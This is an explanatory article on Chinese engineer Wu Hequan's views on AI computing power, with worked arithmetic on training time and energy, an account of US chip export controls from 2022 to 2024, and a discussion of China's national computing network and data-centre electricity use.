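# Wu Hequan on computing power, chips and US export controls as limits on Chinese large models

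## Wu Hequan and how computing power limits a large model

Wu Hequan (邬贺铨, born 1943) is a Chinese telecommunications engineer and a former vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, the country's senior advisory body in that field. He often speaks about computing power (算力), the data-processing capacity that large AI models depend on. Since 2022, US controls on chip exports have made this capacity harder for Chinese companies to buy. His own field is networks. He began at the China Academy of Post and Telecommunications in 1964 and later became vice-president and chief engineer of the China Academy of Telecommunications Technology, according to the World Economic Forum's undated profile, *Wu Hequan*. His review of state-funded telecommunications research, *对我国通信高技术研究的世纪开局的述评* (2004), covers information networks, high-capacity optical transmission and mobile systems beyond the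 third generation. He later led major 3G, 4G and 5G projects and worked on the spread of IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, according to China Daily's *Wu Hequan* (2025), a biography that accompanied an award from the World Internet Conference.

Wu's standing in policy debate owes as much to his posts as to his research. He has been vice-director of the Advisory Committee for State Informatization, director of the expert committee for China's next-generation internet project and president of the Internet Society of China. That experience lets him judge at first hand how data centres connect and how to make separately run centres work together. He was speaking within this expertise when he told the reporter 张 (2026), in *中国工程院院士邬贺铨：建设算力调度平台，就像提供一个“美团”*, that fibre already joins China's computing hubs and that the hard part is real coordination. His experience doesn't give him the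 same authority on economic and market figures. He said in China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025) that every yuan invested in computing power adds 3 to 4 yuan to GDP, and repeated the ratio three months later to Ma (2025), in *China builds platform to hone AI edge*. In September 2026 he put China's share of world computing power at 21% and the American share at 46%, as Li (2026) reported in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*. These reports give no source for the numbers. Wu is probably passing on others' estimates, and they deserve no extra weight because an academician repeated them.

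### What a large model needs

As Ma reported it, Wu's basic claim is that large-scale AI applications cannot run without enough computing power. The amount needed depends on the task. A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed recipe for combining them with a text to predict what comes next. The text goes in and out as tokens, pieces roughly the length of a short word. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token. These "active" parameters determine how much calculation a token requires, but the computer must still keep all the others available.

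Nearly all of that calculation is multiplication and addition, which suits a GPU, a chip that does many calculations in parallel. In practice the term also covers similar AI chips such as Huawei's Ascend. Each chip needs fast memory beside it, or it sits idle waiting for numbers. A hundred billion parameters at two bytes each fill 200 gigabytes, and training takes several times as much because the system must also store the corrections it is working out. No single chip holds all that, so engineers split the model over many chips, which constantly exchange partial results over very fast links. Dong Longfei, a senior vice-president of the chip designer Moore Threads, told 杨 (2026, *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*) that 256 chips are like an orchestra of 256 players, who may each play well alone but run into trouble when they have to play together.

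Software has to divide the work among the chips, keep them synchronized and restart the job when one fails. Ten thousand chips that draw about a kilowatt each also need about ten megawatts of electricity day and night, plus power for cooling. In *算力成底座、AI进实验室*, by the Xinhua reporter 李 (2026), Li Bin of the computer maker Sugon argued that companies must now design calculation, storage, links, power supply and cooling as one system. Dong and Li Bin both sell such systems, so they have an interest in saying this. But researchers with nothing to sell list similar problems in a study of security risks, *大模型时代我国高密度算力安全及发展研究* (王, 龚 and colleagues, 2026). They name five weak points in China's computing power for large models: the supply chain, the hardware, incomplete and dependent software, electricity and cybersecurity.

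This equipment does two different jobs, training and inference. Training sets the model's parameters. The developer runs trillions of tokens through the model, measures how wrong each prediction was and adjusts the parameters slightly, for weeks, on one tightly linked group of chips (a cluster). Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Each request takes far less computing than training and is independent of the others, so a company can spread requests over many sites, but they never stop coming. Zheng Weimin, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University and a member of Wu's academy, put computing power at 70% of training costs and 95% of inference costs in companies that build large models, according to Sun (2024). The China Telecom Research Institute expects inference to make up 80% of China's computing market by 2029, Li reported.

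A shortage of computing power for training delays the next model or makes it smaller, while a shortage for inference limits how many customers can use an existing model. For example, 崔 reported in *算力资源紧张,国产AI如何补上“关键一环”* that the Chinese developer Zhipu limited sales of its coding subscription when new users of its GLM-4.7 models strained its supply. Wu's remark about applications concerns inference more than training.

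Chips run more slowly in practice than their specifications suggest. A manufacturer's quoted peak speed assumes that every circuit is busy all the time, but in use chips wait for data, machines break down and software leaves circuits idle. Utilisation is the share of the peak that the model's own calculations use. Zheng told the trade paper 中国电子报 (2023) that China's supercomputers reach only 10 to 20% of their theoretical speed on real programs. Those are scientific machines with a different mix of work, so the figure does not carry over to AI clusters, though Zheng has also called most clusters of 10,000 GPUs inefficient, in TMTPost's *China's Large AI Models Likely to Lead the World*. Utilisation matters in a country short of chips because doubling it adds as much usable computing power as doubling the number of chips, and requires no export licence.

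### A worked example

The model in this example is invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. It has 100 billion active parameters, and its developer wants to train it on 10 trillion tokens. A widely used rule of thumb gives the work involved:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. When the model makes its prediction, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working back from the error to a correction for each parameter takes about twice as many, which adds 4. The rule leaves out some smaller groups of operations, such as the comparisons between tokens, which grow with the length of a text, but it is close enough for planning. Here it gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

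Suppose the developer has 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and achieves 40% utilisation. Together the chips perform 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second. The training run then takes 1.5 million seconds, or about 17 days.

| Chips | Utilisation | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40% | 17 days |
| 5,000 | 40% | 35 days |
| 10,000 | 20% | 35 days |
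| 5,000 | 20% | 69 days |

Halving the number of chips doubles the training time, because the work still takes about 4.2 million chip-hours. The increase is perhaps slightly less than double in practice, since a smaller cluster is easier to keep fully in use. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, as Gregory Allen told the science committee of the US House of Representatives. That would take under 12 days on 10,000 such chips and about 58 days on 2,000.

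A developer with half the chips can still train the model, but it takes 35 days instead of 17. If the developer will not wait, 5,000 chips can do only half the operations in 17 days, which means half the parameters or half the tokens. The actual delay would be longer than the table shows, because developers make many trial runs before the final one and may also need the same chips to serve customers. A shortage that only delays one generation of models can also put the next out of reach, because the operations required increase quickly as models grow. Ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens mean a hundred times the operations, which would take the original 10,000 chips well over four years, and the model would be obsolete by then.

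The same counting works for inference. A finished model only has to predict, so it needs 2 operations per active parameter for each token. Wu said in September 2026 that tokens drive the demand for computing power and that the two rise in proportion, according to 每日经济新闻's *中国工程院院士邬贺铨：2030年中国算力有望占到全球30%* (2026). This is true for any given model. The invented one spends 2 × 10¹¹ operations on each token, so ten times the tokens take ten times the operations. Wu put China's use at 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026. If the invented model had produced them all, one day's use would have taken 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations, more than four times its entire training. Real services run on models of many sizes, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale, but it explains why an engineer who looks at demand would talk about tokens first. The proportion changes when companies move to smaller models or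 find ways to reuse earlier results. Wu allowed for this in the same speech when he said that efficiency in the use of tokens matters more than volume.

### What a national total leaves out

Chinese officials usually report computing power as a national total in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is a billion billion (10¹⁸) floating-point operations per second, so the invented cluster has a peak of 10 EFLOPS. *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025) reports that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology counted 788 EFLOPS of computing power for AI at the end of June 2025. Nobody in China could have trained the invented model nearly as fast as this total implies, which is a little over five hours at 40% utilisation.

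Computing power figures depend partly on precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Shorter numbers make arithmetic faster but less exact. 杨 reported that Huawei's Ascend 950 system, which links 1,024 chips so that they work like one computer, delivers 1 EFLOPS with 8-bit numbers and 2 EFLOPS with 4-bit numbers. Developers commonly train with 16 or 8 bits and use 4 mainly for inference, so the 4-bit figure is a poor guide to what the system can train.

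Official totals often omit the precision at which computing power was measured, and they are inconsistent. The ministry's figure for the end of 2024 was 280 EFLOPS for all computing, of which 90 were for AI, according to China Daily. Six months later the AI figure alone was 788 EFLOPS, almost nine times as high and far above the earlier total. Yet the ministry's own data showed total computing power growing by about 30% a year, Ma reported. The ministry most likely calculated the two AI figures at different precisions. The figures from mid-2025 onward are more consistent. He Baohong, chief engineer of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, said that AI computing power grew by 177% in the year to June 2026, according to Li. That would bring it to roughly 2,180 EFLOPS. The city of Langfang, near Beijing, has about 200 EFLOPS, which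 张 put at around 10% of the national total for AI. This implies a national total of about 2,000 EFLOPS. Growth since mid-2025 therefore looks real and very fast, but comparisons with 2024 are of little use.

Distance is the harder problem, because no choice of unit removes it. In each training step, every chip works on its share of the text, and then all the chips must combine their corrections before the next step can begin. If the invented run takes 10 million tokens per step, it has a million steps of 1.5 seconds each. Suppose half of the chips are in another province, at the end of a line that carries 100 gigabits per second. The corrections for 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, come to 200 gigabytes, and sending them once takes 16 seconds. The chips would calculate for 1.5 seconds and then stand idle for 16. Engineers are working on faster lines and on training methods that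 exchange corrections less often, both of which reduce the idle time. Such delays help explain why CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025 年）* (2025) defines a very large cluster partly by its fast links. The cluster must have ten thousand to more than a hundred thousand chips, on a network fast enough for total speed to rise almost in proportion to their number.

Even within a single cluster, the largest training run can use fewer chips than are installed. Sugon's cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips opened in July 2026. Li Bin told 李 that it has so far supported pre-training, the main stage of training, on the scale of 10,000 chips.

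Some network engineers hope for much more from long-distance links. Liu Yunjie, another member of Wu's academy, argues in China Daily's *High-speed computing network a strategic project* (2026) that high-performance networks could join China's scattered centres into what amounts to "an enormous supercomputer system". Pooling centres for inference, or for large numbers of separate smaller jobs, needs no breakthrough, since each job can run entirely at whichever centre has room. But for a single very large training run, the sixteen seconds are an obstacle. Wu's own aim, as he described it to 张, is more modest. Some centres are busy while others are idle, and he wants the idle ones to find users. That would help Chinese companies run the models they have, but it would not give any of them a bigger cluster on which to train the next one.

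## 2022 to 2024: US chip controls and Wu's account of the shortage

The US government set out to keep Chinese developers from building bigger clusters. In late August 2022 the Commerce Department ordered the American chip designer Nvidia to stop selling the A100, then its most important chip, to customers in China, as Chen (2023) recounts in *The AI Lockout*. A general rule followed on 7 October, with the stated purpose of keeping China from using advanced chips and supercomputers for weapons, military planning and human rights abuses.

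The rule had several parts, which the lawyers 李, 资 and 高 (2024) describe in *当交易遇见管制（3）*. It put fast chips and chipmaking equipment on the US control list, restricted what buyers could use them for, and limited the help that Americans could give to Chinese chip factories. It also covered certain goods made abroad with American technology. Without that provision, the rule would have left a large gap, because a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures Nvidia's chips.

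### The chip test and how it changed

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached two thresholds. One was a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the threshold. With 8-bit numbers it performs twice as many operations, which gives the same TPP, so a manufacturer can't change the result by quoting a different precision.

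The other threshold was 600 gigabytes per second for the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Fortune (2023) explained that fast links make chips suitable for the data centres that train and run large models.

Nvidia therefore had to change only one of the two. It offered Chinese customers the A800 and later the H800, which do AI calculations as fast as the A100 and its successor, the H100, but exchange data at only 400 gigabytes per second. An exchange that takes one second between H100s takes 2.25 seconds between H800s. Engineers can hide part of this delay by letting the chips calculate while data is moving, so the overall slowdown was smaller. The delay mattered most in training, where chips combine their corrections at every step.

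On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link threshold and required a licence for any data-centre AI chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 also needed one if they had at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre of silicon. This stopped manufacturers from avoiding the rule by dividing one fast chip into several small ones. A second tier covered many chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more and lower densities.

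| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | licence | licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | free | licence |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | licence | licence |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | free | licence |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | free | free |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the second rule. It has fast links and fast memory, but calculates at about a seventh of the H100's speed, so it suits inference better than training.

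The law firm Simpson Thacher & Bartlett (2023) noted in a memorandum to clients that the new rules were due to take effect on 17 November 2023 but applied to certain Nvidia products at once. The commentator 刘戈 wrote in *美国收紧管制,国产大模型需未雨绸缪* that Chinese developers had hoped to place orders before then, but lost the chance on 23 October. According to the memorandum, the rules also restricted data centres built in third countries to supply computing power to China. The department added two Chinese GPU designers, Moore Threads and Biren, to its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to deal with them.

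The controls also covered chipmaking. The 2022 rule restricted equipment for factories that make processors at 14 or 16 nanometres and below, or comparably advanced memory. On 2 December 2024 the department added 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software and 140 entities, most of them Chinese. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that serve as an AI processor's fast memory. The threshold, 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, was low enough to cover all such memory then in production. Chinese designers had bought this memory from abroad, mainly from South Korea, so the rule threatened the output of Chinese AI chips even where a factory could make the processor.

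### The dispute over the controls

Besides the military reasons for the controls, Simpson Thacher & Bartlett described a US strategy of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in AI and supercomputing. Goujon and Kleinhans (2023), in *All In*, saw the United States becoming the de facto regulator of the world's chip industry. China's government objected to this role, called the rules an abuse of export controls, and filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. The United States holds that national security is not a matter for the WTO to judge. The day after the December 2024 rule, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons.

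American critics worried about the cost to their own industry. Nvidia said the first order put $400 million of sales in a single quarter at risk, and China had contributed about $7 billion to its revenue in 2021, according to South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. Nvidia also warned that the restriction could slow its work on the H100, Chen reported. The feared harm did not occur, since worldwide demand for the H100 soon exceeded Nvidia's supply.

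The objection that the controls push China to develop its own chips is stronger, because customers who can't buy from Nvidia need another supplier. Supporters can accept this and still argue that the delay is worthwhile. The disagreement then depends on how long Chinese manufacturers need to catch up, which nobody could measure in 2024.

### What Wu said

Wu's views on computing power from this period appear in two reports that give a venue and at least a year. Neither records him mentioning export controls, Nvidia, high-end GPUs, Chinese chips or the cost of training, or ranking computing power against data, algorithms or talent. He lectures often and may have addressed these subjects elsewhere, but his views on them can't be inferred from his colleagues' opinions.

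On 20 August 2023 Wu spoke at a national conference on computing power in Yinchuan, in north-western China. *New policies planned to drive computing power industry's development* (Ma and Hu, 2023) reports that he said China had passed the United States in AI computing power in 2021 and would pass it in overall computing power in "less than a year or two". These remarks do not describe a shortage, but the same article describes Chinese companies scrambling to launch services like ChatGPT and needing more computing power to do it.

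Ma and Hu give no source for Wu's claim about 2021, and others contradicted it. In *China Has Large-Scale But Weak AI Computing Power, Experts Say*, an AI expert told Jin (2023) that China lagged behind in AI computing and that chip problems were affecting its AI computing centres. In May 2024, a summary in Caixin Global's *Investment Key to China Closing AI Gap With US, SenseTime Executive Says* (2024) put American AI computing power at ten times China's. Differences in the numerical precision used to measure computing power could explain much of the disagreement. An A100 is 16 times as fast with 16-bit numbers as with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so measuring one country at 16 bits and the other at 32 could reverse their ranking.

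Wu's forecast is easier to judge because he later gave figures himself. 每日经济新闻 reported that in September 2026 he gave shares of computing power in which the United States had more than twice as much as China, a year after he had expected China to move ahead.

In 2024 Wu talked more about how China used its computing power. At a seminar on computing standards in Shanghai, reported by the trade outlet 爱集微, he said that training still took up most AI computing worldwide but that inference already dominated in China. He cited a 2023 forecast by the market researcher IDC that inference would reach 72.6% of Chinese AI computing by 2027, but that forecast doesn't show that inference dominated in 2024. Even if he was right, the high share could mean that Chinese companies adopted AI quickly or that they lacked the clusters for more training. Wu himself described growing demand, including from AI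 phones, computers and cars.

At the seminar Wu, a network engineer, recommended common standards for admitting users, classifying computing centres and tasks, and grading applications. Customers could then tell whether an unfamiliar centre was able to run a particular job before sending it there. The proposal fits a complaint that He Baohong of CAICT made at the same event about "islands" of computing power.

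Chinese government policy concentrated on computing capacity. In October 2023 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other agencies issued the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, which set a target of more than 300 EFLOPS by 2025, with 35% of it for AI. The plan also set targets for storage and for delays between data centres. MERICS's *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* treats the building programme as part of China's response to decoupling from the United States.

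China had 280 EFLOPS of computing power by the end of 2024, nearly meeting the plan's target of 300 a year early. But 35% of that target is 105 EFLOPS, which would help to train a large model only if it were in ten clusters of 10,000 chips rather than a thousand clusters of 100.

### Zheng Weimin and the supercomputers

Zheng Weimin, the Tsinghua computer scientist, was much more specific about chips. In July 2024 he described the software and tools around Chinese AI chips as less developed than Nvidia's, Sun reported. He also estimated that developing a model like GPT-4 would take 800 A100s and cost $2 million a month, and that training it would then take 10,000 A100s and cost $200 million. OpenAI has not confirmed these figures, but they are roughly consistent with each other. The development estimate works out to $2,500 per chip per month, and at that rate $200 million pays for 10,000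 chips for eight months. In another speech, covered by TMTPost, Zheng said the whole effort would take 11 months, nearly half of it for preparing data.

In April 2024 Zheng proposed training models on spare supercomputer capacity. In May 2023 a panel in Guiyang had already discussed supercomputing centres as a cheap way to serve large models, according to 贵阳晚报 (2023). Zhang Yunquan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences later argued that China's experience with supercomputers could relieve the bottleneck, 马俊 reported in *多名院士专家谈人工智能*. China already owned the machines, and some ran on Chinese processors, which export rules could not take away. Zheng counted 13 national supercomputing centres in 2023, according to 中国电子报.

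Training the invented model from the worked example takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and China's largest supercomputers perform about 10¹⁸ per second. At 20% of that speed, the upper end of what Zheng said real programs achieve, the run would take 347 days. However, supercomputer speeds are quoted for 64-bit numbers, and a model needs only 16-bit ones. If the machine handled those four times as fast, the run would take 87 days, somewhat longer than on 5,000 of the example's AI chips at the same utilisation. That would be useful to a university or a smaller company, but the machine could do nothing else during those three months, and programmers would first have to adapt the training software to its unusual processors.

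### Where the shortage came from

Part of the shortage came from worldwide demand, as buyers everywhere competed for the same chips after the success of ChatGPT. 李佳师 reported in August 2023 that the price of an A100 had risen by 68.75% between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, and that an H100 cost more than $40,000. Chinese developers would have faced high prices and long waits even without US export controls.

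The controls also had gaps and delays. Washington let Nvidia fill A100 and H100 orders through its Hong Kong facility until September 2023, and the A800 and H800 remained legal until October. Companies with money and foresight bought early. Deng reported in *Tencent can shoulder latest US tech export restrictions* that Tencent, the first to order the H800, said it had enough to develop its Hunyuan model. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. In 2024 foreign manufacturers still held nearly 70% of China's AI chip market, an industry source told 崔. The controls were harder on companies that started late or could not afford a stockpile. Pan reported in *Tech war* that the research firm TrendForce estimated a company might need more than 30,000 A100s to bring a GPT model to market, and few stockpiles could have been that large.

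China's own building programme made the shortage worse. 环球网 reported that by mid-2024 China had built or was building more than 250 AI computing centres, but that only a dozen or so had clusters of more than 10,000 chips. 爱集微 described those clusters as still planned. A centre with 1,000 of the chips in the example would take 174 days to train the hypothetical model at 40% utilisation, however many similar centres there were. Some centres also lacked customers, according to 爱集微, while other buyers could not get the chips they wanted.

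Weak software is harder to separate from the controls. According to 环球网, Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, said in 2024 that China had dozens of kinds of AI chip with different software, and that failures increased as clusters grew. American companies also have failures in large clusters. The controls partly explain the variety of chips, because developers who could buy Nvidia's chips all used its CUDA software and had little reason to adapt their programs to anything else.

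Liu Qingfeng, the founder of the AI company iFlytek, said in August 2023 that Huawei's GPU had matched the A100 (Li Panpan, 2023, *Huawei's GPU capability is already the same as that of Nvidia A100*). Liu was working closely with Huawei and had reason to praise its chip. But chip speed was not the only concern, and Zheng was still warning in October 2026 that adapting software to each chip can cancel the advantage of a low purchase price (张晓慧, 2026, *郑纬民：国产算力不能只看芯片，软件生态也是关键*).

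The export controls were probably the main constraint on the largest training runs by the end of 2024. They cut off the fastest chips and then the memory needed to build substitutes, and better scheduling could not replace either. Domestic causes look more important for inference and smaller models, because China already had chips that met those needs and some were idle. Wu's standards would have helped there. No published figure divides the shortage between export controls and domestic causes, and total capacity in EFLOPS cannot be used to do so because it includes idle chips as well as busy ones.

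## 2025 and 2026: a national computing network and the electricity for it

The Chinese government wants to put idle data centres to use through a national computing network (全国一体化算力网), which would send work to wherever chips are free. The network builds on East Data West Computing (东数西算), a project that began in 2022 to move computing work from eastern China to data centres in the west. Planners named eight hubs: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao area, Chengdu-Chongqing, Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia. They also chose ten clusters where they want companies to build.

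Eastern China has most of the data-centre customers but little spare land or electricity, while the west has plenty of both and cooler air. By 2022, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had been building large data centres for six or seven years, but operators had filled less than half of the racks in the west, according to the trade paper 中国电子报 (2022).

### Which work can go west

In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT appeared, Wu told a conference that data centres in western China should concentrate on "cold" data, which users seldom access. According to 中国电子报, cold data make up 80% of the total, and the related work includes backups, old medical images, log analysis, rendering and model training. Centres in the east would keep video calls, finance, remote medicine and inference.

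The reason is the delay in sending data over long distances. Light in a fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a signal takes at least 20 milliseconds to reach a centre 2,000 kilometres away and return. Switches and indirect routes add to that. Xia Zhongmou, chief architect of the chip company Taichu (太初), told Zhang that the delay can exceed 50 milliseconds when users in Beijing or Shenzhen use a centre in western China.

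A delay of a twentieth of a second is too long for a trading system but not for a chatbot. If a chatbot writes 50 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds, and nobody will notice that it started slightly late. Wu's list therefore looks too strict on inference, at least for chat. Distance matters more for agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, because an agent that calls a distant model 200 times in sequence loses ten seconds to the same delay. Where inference can run matters a great deal, because a government research institute expects inference to make up 85% of demand for AI computing by 2030, as 王 (2026) reported in *2026世界计算大会发布中国算力发展十大趋势*.

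Engineers can send a whole training job to one distant centre with little delay. At four bytes per token, the 10 trillion tokens for the model in the 17-day example take up 40 terabytes, which a line of 100 gigabits per second carries in under an hour. The long waits arise only when engineers split one run between distant centres.

### How the dispatch platform should work

A 2025 government action plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, describes how the network works. Each centre registers its machines under a common code that gives their owner, location, type and specification, then reports how busy they are. Wu told 张 that centres should also post their service quality and prices, and that the platform needs similar data about the network. A customer compares the offers and picks one. Standard software interfaces let the program and its data move to that centre, which runs the job. The platform meters the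 use so that the customer can pay, for example by the chip-hour. The plan aims to connect most of the country's public computing power under common standards by 2028.

Wu compared this to Meituan, the Chinese food-delivery app. He said people had to go out and recruit restaurants for Meituan, because building the app was not enough to get them all to join. He expects a national platform, a platform for each province, and perhaps others for particular kinds of business.

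The comparison with Meituan works well for recruitment but less well for delivery. Meituan brings a finished meal to the customer, whereas a computing customer has to send its data and program to an unfamiliar centre. The customer must trust the centre with the data, and the program must run on whatever chips the centre has, which is difficult given China's mix of chip types. Centre owners may also hesitate, since the platform would show their load and prices to competitors.

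Ma reported that ten provinces and municipalities had connected to the platform by August 2025, along with more than 100 suppliers and 1,000 registered companies. At a national conference in September 2026, the organisers announced that the platform could monitor computing power across the whole country. But customers seem able to book only a small part of that power. A dispatch centre that opened in Xiong'an that week reaches all eight hubs and 44 pools of machines in 19 provinces, but has about 27 EFLOPS in total, according to a notice in the financial newspaper 证券时报. That is a little over 1% of the 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing power in use in June 2026, assuming both figures are for the same precision. Other platforms have their own pools.

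Ma gives one success story, of a Beijing healthcare company that ran an AI job in Ningxia for 10,000 yuan, when buying and maintaining servers would have cost over 2 million yuan. Most of the saving probably came from renting instead of buying, which the company could also have done in Beijing.

Xia, who supports the network, said it had progressed slowly for years and missed its planned goals. Builders had connected the lines but left each centre to run on its own. Wu likewise holds that fibre already links the hubs, while some centres are overloaded and others idle. Xia expects faster progress now because some centres have run short of capacity, which gives their customers a reason to look for it elsewhere.

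### Growth, shares and tokens

Wu bases his economic case on a ratio he gave twice in 2025, 3 to 4 yuan of GDP for every yuan spent on computing power. *算力“冠军”，何以“胜算”？* (Hebei Daily, 2026) quoted it the following September, again without a source. None of the three articles specifies how long the gain takes or separates growth caused by computing power from growth that would have happened anyway. The spending could cover chips alone or also buildings and power lines, which would change the ratio.

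The gain is not automatic. Hebei, the province around Beijing, has more AI computing power in use than any other province, at 556 EFLOPS, but ranked only tenth for big-data industry revenue in 2025, at 34.8 billion yuan. Most of its data centres either serve the internet companies that own them or rent out racks, and most of the users are in other provinces. Wu advised Hebei to use its capacity to develop applications and build industries from them. Hebei Daily suggested starting with steel, machinery and medicine.

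That advice is sensible for a provincial government but matters less for the country, because a network that lets Beijing companies use machines in Hebei is working as intended, and China's GDP is the same whichever province records the gain. Renting out racks does bring in little money, though. Pei Yong, who runs a data centre in Shijiazhuang, told the paper that an investment takes ten years to pay back with racks, five with computing power and less than two with tokens. He sells tokens himself, and his estimate holds only as long as demand lasts.

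Wu's world shares need more caution. Besides putting China at 21% and the United States at 46% in September 2026, he said that China could reach 30% by 2030 under the plan for the national network. To get there, China's computing power must grow about 9% a year faster than the world total for four years:

(30 ÷ 21)^(1/4) ≈ 1.093

China is part of that total, so it would have to outpace the rest of the world by nearly 13% a year. The research institute that Wang cites thinks China's AI computing power could reach 10,000 EFLOPS in 2030, up from 2,592 in September 2026. That means growth of about 40% a year, compared with 146% in the past year. At 40%, China would reach Wu's 30% share only if the world total grew by no more than about 28% a year. If the world total also grew by 40% a year, China's share would stay at 21%.

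In 证券时报's report of the speech, Wu did not say how these shares were calculated. If his 21% refers to the 2,185 EFLOPS of June 2026, which a survey released at the same conference measured at 16-bit precision, the American total would be about 4,800 EFLOPS. The comparisons from 2023 and 2024 ranged from a Chinese lead to a ten-to-one American lead. They don't help check this estimate, because nothing suggests that they counted the same kinds of machine at the same precision.

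Wu's remarks on tokens are more useful. He said that agents and falling prices drive up consumption, and recent figures support his preference for efficiency over volume. China's daily use rose from 140 trillion tokens in March 2026 to more than 500 trillion by the end of June. The head of the National Data Administration gave the June figure at the conference 王 covered. If computing power and tokens rise in proportion, as Wu also said, the computing power in use must have more than tripled in about three months. It seems more likely that the government widened its count or that services moved to smaller models and reused earlier results.

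### Does moving the work save anything?

*Decarbonizing data centers through regional bits migration*, a 2025 study by Zhang, Li and Wang from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, modelled moving half of the data-centre work along three routes. It compared this with sending western electricity east over long power lines, which lose 5 to 6% on the way.

| Route | Electricity use | Carbon emissions | CO₂ per kWh, east and west |
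|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing to Inner Mongolia | −9.8% | +24.9% | 661 g and 917 g |
| Shanghai to Sichuan | −4.8% | −79.6% | 532 g and 112 g |
| Guangzhou to Guizhou | −12.5% | −10.7% | nearly equal |

All three routes save electricity, since sending data uses far less energy than power lines lose in carrying electricity. Data centers in Inner Mongolia and Guizhou also need less cooling, though those in Sichuan need slightly more than those in Shanghai. Carbon emissions depend mainly on how each province generates its electricity. Sichuan has abundant hydropower, but Inner Mongolia relies mostly on thermal power stations, so moving computing there from Beijing raises emissions even though it uses less electricity.

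No route paid for itself, even with local discounts on electricity, because a second data centre costs far more than the energy it saves. This objection applies to new western centres that merely take work from eastern ones. It does not apply to the half-empty racks of 2022, because their owners had already spent the money. Zhang and colleagues make an exception for centres that somebody has to build anyway, which probably covers most of what China is building now, with AI computing power more than doubling in a year.

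The study also found that the existing lines between east and west had too little bandwidth for the project. This qualifies Wu's point about fibre, since a cable can link two hubs and still carry too little data. The study estimated that new dedicated lines would cost little compared with the data centres.

### The electricity that training uses

Reports of Wu's speeches and interviews give no figure for the energy used in training. The closest he comes is his advice in 2022 to train models in the west. In the 17-day example, the 10,000 chips, at 1 kilowatt each including their share of the server, draw 10 megawatts for 417 hours and use 4.2 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Cooling and power equipment add to this. Engineers measure the addition with PUE, which is a data centre's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment, so the ideal is 1.0. New centres in the hubs achieve 1.2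 to 1.3, while traditional air-cooled ones have long stayed above 1.8, according to *数据中心建设强化“算电协同”* (赖奇春 and 黄鑫, 2026).

4.2 GWh × 1.2 ≈ 5 GWh

4.2 GWh × 1.8 ≈ 7.5 GWh

A developer with half the chips uses the same energy over twice the time. Lower utilisation does increase energy use, because chips still draw much of their power while waiting for data.

Training the hypothetical model takes five GWh, a tiny part of national consumption, and inference soon uses more. If the model produced 500 trillion tokens a day at the same efficiency, it would use about 83 GWh daily, as much as 17 training runs. That is 30 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year. Many real models need less calculation per token, but Wu has reason to look at tokens first when considering electricity, too.

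Published totals for 2025 electricity use differ. The National Energy Administration counted 170 billion kWh for computing centres, or 1.6% of national consumption (杨静 and 张昊哲, 2026, *算电协同（上）*). 赖奇春 and 黄鑫 give 196 billion kWh for data centres, or 1.9%. The two percentages imply nearly the same national consumption, so the difference must come from which centres each total includes.

Older figures also fit the 196 billion kWh for 2025 better than the 170 billion. 赖奇春 and 黄鑫 report 130 billion kWh for 2022, and CAICT's *中国绿色算力发展研究报告（2024年）* (2024) puts the 2023 total at 150 billion, for 8.1 million standard racks in use. Growth of roughly 15% a year connects these figures to 196 billion in 2025. Hebei Daily reported that the 170 billion was about 30% higher than the year before, which puts 2024 at some 130 billion, below CAICT's figure for 2023. The energy administration probably uses a narrower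 definition, perhaps one that omits small server rooms.

The administration expects computing to use 800 billion kWh in 2030, about 6% of national consumption, with more than 100 billion added each year, as 孙 and 杨 (2026) reported in *“十五五”全国算力用电量预计年均新增1000亿千瓦时以上*. This is much more electricity than the forecast of 10,000 EFLOPS would seem to require. Ten million chips like those in the example would supply that much computing power, and at a PUE of 1.2 they would use 105 billion kWh a year if they ran constantly. Chips that need three times the power would use only about 315 billion. Ordinary servers and storage account for part of the rest, but the energy planners seem to be allowing for a good deal more AI than the computing forecast includes.

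### Bringing the power to the chips

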